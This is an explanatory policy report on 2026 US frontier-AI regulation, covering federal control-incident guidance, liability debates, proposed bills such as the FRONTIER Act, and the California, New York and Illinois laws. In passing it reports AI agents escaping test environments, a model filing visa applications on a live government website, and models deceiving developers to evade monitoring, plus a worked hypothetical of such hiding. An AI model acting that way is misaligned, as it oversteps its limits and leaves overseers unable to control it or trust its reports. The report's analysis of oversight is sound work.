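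A "super intelligence control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself.

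The definition of a control incident excludes cases caused primarily by an attacker's instructions, such as an agent obeying a command hidden in a web page. Much red-teaming consists of people trying to trick a model into misbehaving, so a red team's successful attack would usually not count. The definition would still cover an agent that escaped its test environment unprompted during the same exercise.

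A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer argues that near-misses are valuable because an accident reveals one failure, while a collection of close calls can show which controls nearly fail again and again. The guidance sets up channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies. It also recommends that developers:

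- preserve the evidence and keep logs that nobody can quietly alter
- reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause
- write a report afterwards
- strengthen the controls before they restart the system

The notice is supposedly compulsory but gives companies little detail, while the detailed guidance is optional. They also cover different events. Hoefer describes the Force as looking broadly at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), while the guidance covers only models that cross a boundary by themselves. A developer whose model was jailbroken might have to tell the Force about it and find nothing in the guidance on how. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary who helps lead the Force, is responsible for building the reporting system, which could resolve these mismatches.

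### From threatening liability to limiting it

In October the administration presented lawsuits as an alternative to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up future fights over who pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue AI agents at all.

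Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer. The main federal computer-crime statute generally requires that a person intentionally accessed a system. When a model breaks in without instructions, prosecutors may not be able to find a person who intended it. A victim could instead sue the developer for negligence, but would have to persuade a court that the developer should have foreseen and prevented the break-in.

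Liability also discourages companies from being candid. Hoefer points out that a good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is information a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want.

At a White House meeting on 12 November, officials from the Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) calls this a turnaround from the previous month's threats. Its account of the meeting comes from an administration official who spoke anonymously because the meeting was private. Each agency would have to decide whether to follow the advice.

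The idea has a good precedent. Since the 1970s, US pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system have generally avoided penalties from the aviation regulator. That protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots know the conditions in advance. The advice to agencies, as Eastland describes it, is much looser and concerns only regulators. Even if every federal agency followed it, private plaintiffs could still sue and states could still enforce their own laws, so a company's lawyers would have reason to keep a report short.

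The Force's approach now combines an obligation to report, with no stated penalty for failing to, and a proposed reward for companies that do. The reward may matter more to a company deciding whether to report, because it faces a real risk of punishment by a regulator, while the penalty for not reporting is so far hypothetical. Clayton told the November meeting that more companies could join the accord and that he was still working with the signatories on shared standards.

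| Measure | Legal force | What developers share | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (from August 2024; three more in May 2026) | Voluntary agreements | Access to models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | CAISI |
| Executive Order 14409 (2 June 2026) | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Access to models with strong hacking abilities, for up to 30 days before partners get them | Federal government, then trusted partners |
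| Export-control directive (12 June 2026) | Binding on Anthropic; since ended | No test results; it restricted access to the models | Not applicable |
| Request to test before the UK institute (September 2026) | Executive request | Early access to models | US agencies first |
| White House accord (29 September 2026) | Company pledge without penalties | Reports on internal controls and outside audits | Each company's own board committee |
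| Executive order on terminology (29 September 2026) | Binds agencies | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Super Intelligence Force notice (9 October 2026) | Described as mandatory; no stated penalty | Security incidents | Federal government |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (16 October 2026) | Voluntary guidance | Control incidents and near-misses | The three agencies |
| Advice to limit liability (12 November 2026) | Recommendation to agencies | Nothing itself; meant to encourage incident reports | Federal government |

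## What would the proposed federal laws add?

No statute lets the executive branch demand safety test results from every frontier developer, so it mostly has to ask for them. Members of Congress have proposed several statutes that would grant this power, but none had become law by December 2026. Any bill that has not passed expires when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors then have to reintroduce it.

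### The main proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of events such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and supply the information the department asked for. A developer that released a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Publishing an open-source system counts as a release, according to Congress.wiki's copy of the bill. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has classified computers and weapons experts.

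The FRONTIER Act comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It grew out of a broader discussion draft they released in June 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House received the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July and referred it to two committees the same day.

Democratic Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would create an AI Safety Board and give reviewers access to a model 45 days before release. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner said he would keep trying.

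Cruz was negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, let companies challenge a block in federal court, and override state laws. The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November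 election and the new Congress.

| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Who would test | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Take part in a federal testing programme before release | Energy Department | Introduced; sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a safety framework and test results, report incidents, pay for outside checks | Developers, checked by private organisations | Introduced; referred to two House committees in July 2026 |
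| Warner's bill | Give access 45 days before release | Reviewers for an AI Safety Board | Introduced; Cruz blocked quick passage on 29 September 2026 |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Take reasonable steps against catastrophic risks | In dispute | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

Other members of Congress want to go further. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

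### What the FRONTIER Act would compel

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets them out as follows:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a new model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents.
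- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework. It must commission an independent audit every year, register with the Commerce Department, and normally send it a summary every three months of the risks from using its models internally.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess it continuously.

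Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The Super Intelligence Force's October notice left the start of the deadline vague. Incidents include stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that a model that briefly left its test environment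 was never out of control. This kind of dispute can last years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

The bill would require a large developer to explain, in a framework, how it assesses dangerous capabilities and uses outside assessors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days, and could demand adversarial testing or accept something much weaker. The bill does not directly order anyone to red-team a model. The word "red-teaming" appears only in the section on state laws, which bars states from imposing their own rules on disclosing red-teaming results.

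### Informing the government or stopping a release

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give officials test results but almost no power over the model. A developer could not lawfully release a model without taking part in the testing programme, but the model would not have to meet any set standard, so a company that cooperated fully could still release it after an alarming result. Warner's bill would give officials access 45 days before release, which at least leaves them time to warn the company or use another legal power.

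The FRONTIER Act would not require approval before release either, but it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer uses it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

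"Imminent" may be a weaker limit than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Because this definition requires only that the risk be present, not the catastrophic event, a Secretary could argue that any material risk that exists today qualifies. Courts would probably have to decide how much more "imminent" requires.

The same section would also restrain the president, because it would be the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. A directive like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 would be unenforceable if it were based substantially on that risk, though officials could still give a different reason.

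Licensed verifiers would apply another standard. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model should bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage:

expected damage = 0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion

The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1% but fails if it is 2%, which makes the expected damage $40 billion. No red team can tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 2% chance, so the verdict would depend largely on the verifier's assumptions. The bill also does not specify how to weigh deaths against commercial benefits.

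The two best-known company proposals differ on whether officials should have a veto. In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but not approve or block their release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation regulation, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

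### An evaluation with a deadline

OpenAI's blueprint would also require CAISI to finish each evaluation within a period set by law. If CAISI ran out of time for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. None of the four congressional proposals includes this rule, but it shows how a mandatory test can depend on an agency's budget.

Suppose the law allows 30 days for testing, and a thorough evaluation occupies one team for all 30. An agency with three teams can test three models a month. If five developers submit models in the same month, two can legally be released untested. The agency could instead spread its teams across all five, but every evaluation would be shallower. This could happen without any coordination between developers, because they often release models in quick succession to keep up with one another.

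Khan calls this the crux of the design, because the rule is weakest when the agency is most overloaded. She estimates that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. The agency would struggle to hire experts, whom AI companies pay much better, and to build classified computing facilities. Computing power would be less of a problem, because running a finished model costs far less than training one. By May 2026, CAISI had averaged roughly two evaluations a month since its first agreements, but outsiders can't judge how thorough they were.

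Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model indefinitely, and officials could delay a company they disliked without having to justify a refusal. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. She suggests either funding the agency according to the number of models it has to test, or having a missed deadline trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. US drug regulation offers a precedent for the first option. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the regulator hire reviewers and meet target dates, but a drug is not automatically approved if the regulator misses its date.

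The FRONTIER Act avoids the deadline problem by not requiring a government test before release. It still depends on capacity, because the duty to hire a licensed verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on work. If no organisation qualifies, the duty never begins. The bill itself provides no money for the Under Secretary's office beyond fees that cover the cost of registration. It also drops a part of the June draft that, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would have established CAISI in law.

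### Who should do the testing?

Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training, but they also profit from a favourable result. Every proposal adds some outside check, but the Senate negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Stan reports that Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts.

The FRONTIER Act would leave most testing to developers and use private organisations to check them in two ways. Large developers would face a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their frameworks are good enough. Other large developers would face only the audit, even if their models were just as dangerous.

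The developer would choose and pay both its auditors and its verifiers. The bill bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payments that depend on the audit's results. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would review the verifiers' independence every year, but not that of firms that do only the yearly audits.

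These rules don't remove the incentive to please a client. Only about five companies are likely to be in the top tier, so a verifier that lost one of them would lose a fifth of its possible customers. Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them, but the FRONTIER Act requires neither. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which might persuade cautious firms to enter the market but would take away one reason to be careful. Most of their incentive to be careful would then have to come from the threat of losing their licence. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

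Khan questions whether the government needs private assessors. They make sense when there are too many products for officials to check, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. With about five leading developers, officials could do the testing themselves, perhaps sooner, and could more easily use classified information about weapons. She accepts that a mix of government and private testing may become necessary as the number of models grows. For now, her argument favours government testing if Congress pays for it, since an underfunded agency would be independent but might test very little.

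### Who sees the results?

Some redaction is reasonable, since full results could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. But if a developer alone decides what to remove, it can cite those reasons to hide embarrassing findings. Khan warns that the categories in OpenAI's blueprint are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She recommends giving a regulator the complete results and having someone settle disputes over redactions.

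The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month after her analysis, would do much of this. Developers could redact parts of a published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety or national security. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The drafting is inconsistent, since another clause would give officials only the redacted version of the yearly audit.

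Licensed verifiers would send their reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have to review it. Journalists and independent researchers could not force a review, and the bill exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests.

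Incident reports would stay confidential, but starting in 2028 Congress would receive a yearly summary without company names. Confidentiality might make companies more candid, but also keep customers from learning which developers repeatedly lose control of their models.

### The case for and against a federal law

Several supporters cite the incidents of summer 2026. A sponsor quoted in the FRONTIER Act release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office pointed to a leading AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley welcomed the administration's existing informal testing of some models but wanted a law to make sure it continued. Obernolte also argues that a law would give developers "clear rules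 of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI also urged Congress on 9 September 2026 to pass binding rules before adjourning. It wanted common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting, stronger cybersecurity, and monitoring for misalignment. Developers would also have to give written notice when a model got around security controls, and models would have to pass through "alignment-evaluation gates" before release. A gate that a model could fail would go further than OpenAI's June blueprint, in which the company argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI development.

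The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, replied that companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. None of the four main proposals contains a moratorium, though his objection is fair against a ban like the one Sanders wants. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, but his administration has relied mostly on requests and pledges.

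Cruz's position is harder to determine. He has long argued for light regulation, and in 2025 he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. But he also wrote that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks and was frustrated by the lack of agreement. Under unanimous consent, he did not have to give a reason for blocking Warner's bill. If he had let it pass, the Senate would have approved Warner's scheme before the one Cruz was still negotiating.

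Other critics think the proposals are too weak, especially if they replace state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower but has no end date. It would override state rules for developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It would not affect state laws on how people use AI, including civil rights and consumer protection laws, as long as they put no duties on how developers build, test or release models. The change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer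 group, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, still wanted critical changes. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included the group told senators to let states go beyond any federal minimum.

The timing could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Discussing OpenAI's blueprint, Khan warned that Congress might override state laws before the federal replacement worked. The FRONTIER Act carries the same risk. Its pre-emption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would get at least a year to publish their frameworks and commission their first audits. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ties pre-emption to the start of the federal duties.

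### Do large companies want rules that keep rivals out?

When a leading company asks for regulation, critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules or the regulator to suit itself. OpenAI can afford lawyers, auditors and a large safety team, which a start-up may not be able to afford. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the point where a new company reaches the frontier.

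The usual reply is that the costly duties apply only to companies that are already rich. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs no audit until it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. If each yearly audit cost $5 million, which is only an assumption, three would cost $15 million, or 1.5% of that spending. Audits would have to cost many times more to decide whether such a company could compete. A delay of several months before each release would be a much greater burden, but the Act imposes none.

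The lowest tier is more likely to cover small companies, because it has no minimum revenue or spending. A small company could fall into this tier by fine-tuning an open model, since the bill counts the compute used in the original training as well as in later changes. It would then have to publish a report and disclose incidents. This would cost far less than an audit, but could still be difficult if the company knew little about how the original developer had trained the model. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold to exempt such companies, but could not lower it to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

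Capture can also happen after a law passes, and the thresholds don't prevent it. Khan points out that whoever designs the tests largely decides what counts as dangerous, and that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it would evaluate. The government needs some help from these companies because they have much of the expertise. It would also have to hire their former employees, who may want to return. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and leaving the final decision to the public agency. She also notes that conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods matter for staff who move between the agency and the companies.

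OpenAI's motives are therefore weak evidence of whether its proposals are good. A rule that a company wants because it hurts smaller rivals can still uncover dangerous models. But details that favour the company proposing them deserve suspicion, including a deadline that lets a developer release its model if the agency is too short-staffed to meet it.

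## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

While Congress has debated its bills, three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three mainly require disclosure, and lawmakers wrote them after a stricter California bill failed.

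### The bill that California's governor vetoed

In 2024, the California legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits and let the state's attorney general sue over violations that led to serious harm. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, SB 1047 also put duties on auditors and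 on companies that rent out computing power.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after heavy opposition from industry. CSIS counts the shutdown requirement among the bill's most controversial parts, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds liability for developers. Newsom instead objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

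SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and applies regardless of how people use the model. The main change was to developers' duties, which suggests that how demanding those duties were affected the outcome more than the threshold did.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to include transparency rules for developers. According to Brookings, the reasoning was to start with structured transparency and build up the evidence that future regulation would need. The expanded bill left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, ban on risky releases and liability rules.

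New York's legislature passed the RAISE bill in June 2025. The bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, and IAPP reports that it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers. In March 2026 she signed the final version, which brought the law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

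### Who has to comply

The three laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. Their texts are available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Catastrophic risk has the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than another such model. For example, a developer whose model explains how to make a poison can argue that similar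 instructions are available in a library.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, which must cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not test results. These developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

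In all three states, however, the penalty clauses for these duties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under these clauses, though state officials might find another law to use against it.

### Does any of them require red-teaming?

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they handle ten subjects. These include how they decide which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they check a model for those capabilities, what precautions they apply as a result, and how they use outside assessors. Developers choose the tests and thresholds, and none of the laws requires red-teaming or any other particular test.

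When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to disclose how many attacks its testers tried, how long they had, or whether they tested the model with its safeguards switched off. A summary could therefore report that the model had not reached the company's threshold for biological weapons without showing how thoroughly it was tested.

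The laws make a developer's own promises enforceable by requiring it to comply with its framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, stresses that the commitments in a Californian framework are legally binding. If a framework promises that biologists will spend two weeks attacking every new model, California can fine the company for failing to do this. A company that promises only "appropriate testing" faces much less risk of a fine, so the rule gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

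New York's law partly addresses this in two ways. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase California's law lacks. It also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, including further reporting requirements. It is unclear how much detail the office will demand, and the law doesn't explicitly let it prescribe a test.

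A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could in principle drop a test, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more optimistic about the design. It argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they act too late. SB 53 is meant to reduce both risks by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. According to the report, California's early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort through incident reports, will set the pattern for years.

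SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The law gives no agency the right to test a model or to see the records behind a published summary. It lets developers redact what they publish under rules similar to those in the FRONTIER Act but, unlike that bill, doesn't require them to send officials a complete copy. Officials can sue over a materially false or misleading statement, but they first need some reason to suspect one. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

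### What goes to the state

Companies may use a model internally for months before they release it, with no release report during that time. All three laws therefore require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, but in New York, the state's office has to agree to the change.

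Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

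These deadlines matter less than they appear to, because few events count. The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

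If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody got hurt, and by then a 72-hour deadline would be of little use. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would cover the theft itself. Most of the 2026 incidents that alarmed Washington would probably not count under the state rules either. For example, an Anthropic model under test filed visa applications on a live government website. Nobody died or was injured, so the company would have had to report it only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. *Trust but Verify* says California still needs to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

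Incident reports can be very short. A developer has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and add "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It doesn't have to identify the root cause or describe a fix, both of which the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 covers. Under the RAISE Act, New York's office could also make rules requiring information from after an incident.

The public will see only anonymous yearly totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

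### Whistleblowers and penalties

These laws don't let officials inspect the models, so officials depend heavily on employees to report what a company is hiding. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable colleague that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

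If the company punishes an employee anyway, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the disclosure.

An engineer with no safety role gets less protection. Kodama and Chen point out that a general Californian law covers any employee who reports an apparent violation of SB 53. But a model can be dangerous without its developer violating SB 53, because the law leaves so much to the developer's discretion. An engineer who reported only the danger might have to rely on other laws.

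Illinois copied most of these protections and added its emergency management agency to the bodies an employee can report to. It left out SB 53's special right to sue, so an employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section and requires no internal reporting channel, but the state's labour law already protects employees who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health or safety. Wilson Sonsini reports that Connecticut has also adopted protections modelled on California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, as part of a broader AI law.

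| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also to the attorney general |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
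| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, with a right to sue | None | Yes, without its own right to sue |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only the attorney general can bring a case for these penalties. No state can use these laws to stop a model's release or have it withdrawn, even if a test shows it could cause a catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this one of its main criticisms, arguing that officials who learn of an imminent catastrophe need legal authority to act quickly. States may have other emergency powers, but lawmakers didn't write those with AI models in mind.

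### How outside checks came and went

SB 1047 would have required audits from the start of 2026. The report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing it also favoured having outside experts test a model's performance and weaknesses. But neither California nor New York requires any outside check.

CSIS traces what happened. The first version of the RAISE bill required developers to bring in a third party, which drew fierce opposition, and the final law does not. SB 53 went the other way and then back again. It began without such a requirement, gained one in July 2025 and had lost it by the time the bill reached the governor. Both laws now require developers only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and "not at all" is a lawful answer. (Some commentary still describes the RAISE Act as requiring audits, including JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, but the amended text has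 no such duty.)

Illinois lawmakers kept the audit requirement but amended the bill to answer concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others, according to Capitol News Illinois. The changes clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028. The bill then passed almost unanimously, according to Fortune (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

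Illinois requires an audit of the developer's compliance. The auditor checks whether the company published what it had to and followed its own framework, and assesses its internal controls, but nobody has to test the model again. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit more broadly, as a safety audit "of frontier AI models".

Within those limits, the developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The rules against conflicts of interest match those for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits, and here too the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state receives the same redacted copy, so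 the auditor may know considerably more than the officials who enforce the law.

### One developer in three states

Suppose a developer had $2 billion in revenue in 2026. On Monday 15 March 2027 it releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and offers it in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 10 May, its engineers establish that the model has been hiding actions from the company's monitoring during ordinary internal work, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is in immediate danger. The company would have to do roughly the following:

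1. Before the release, it publishes a safety framework on its website for California and New York. It also files a disclosure statement with New York's new office and another with Illinois's emergency management agency, naming its owners and contacts, and pays a share of what each state spends on administering its law.
2. By the moment of release on 15 March, it publishes the report on the model, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results. One document can serve all three states if the summaries are machine-readable, which only Illinois requires.
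3. Every three months, unless it has arranged another schedule, it sends each state a summary of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally.
4. By 9 a.m. on Thursday 13 May, it reports the incident to New York's office and to the emergency management agency and attorney general of Illinois.
5. By 25 May, it reports the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services.
6. In 2028, it publishes a framework for Illinois, probably the same one, and hires an auditor.

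If the model had put somebody in imminent danger, the company would also have had to alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 11 May. If its engineers had seen convincing logs the previous Friday, the 72 hours would have started then, and the first reports would have been due on Monday morning.

In Illinois, the release report has no start date of its own, so it seems to be due from January 2027. But it must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. This company would be safest using the framework it already needs in California and New York.

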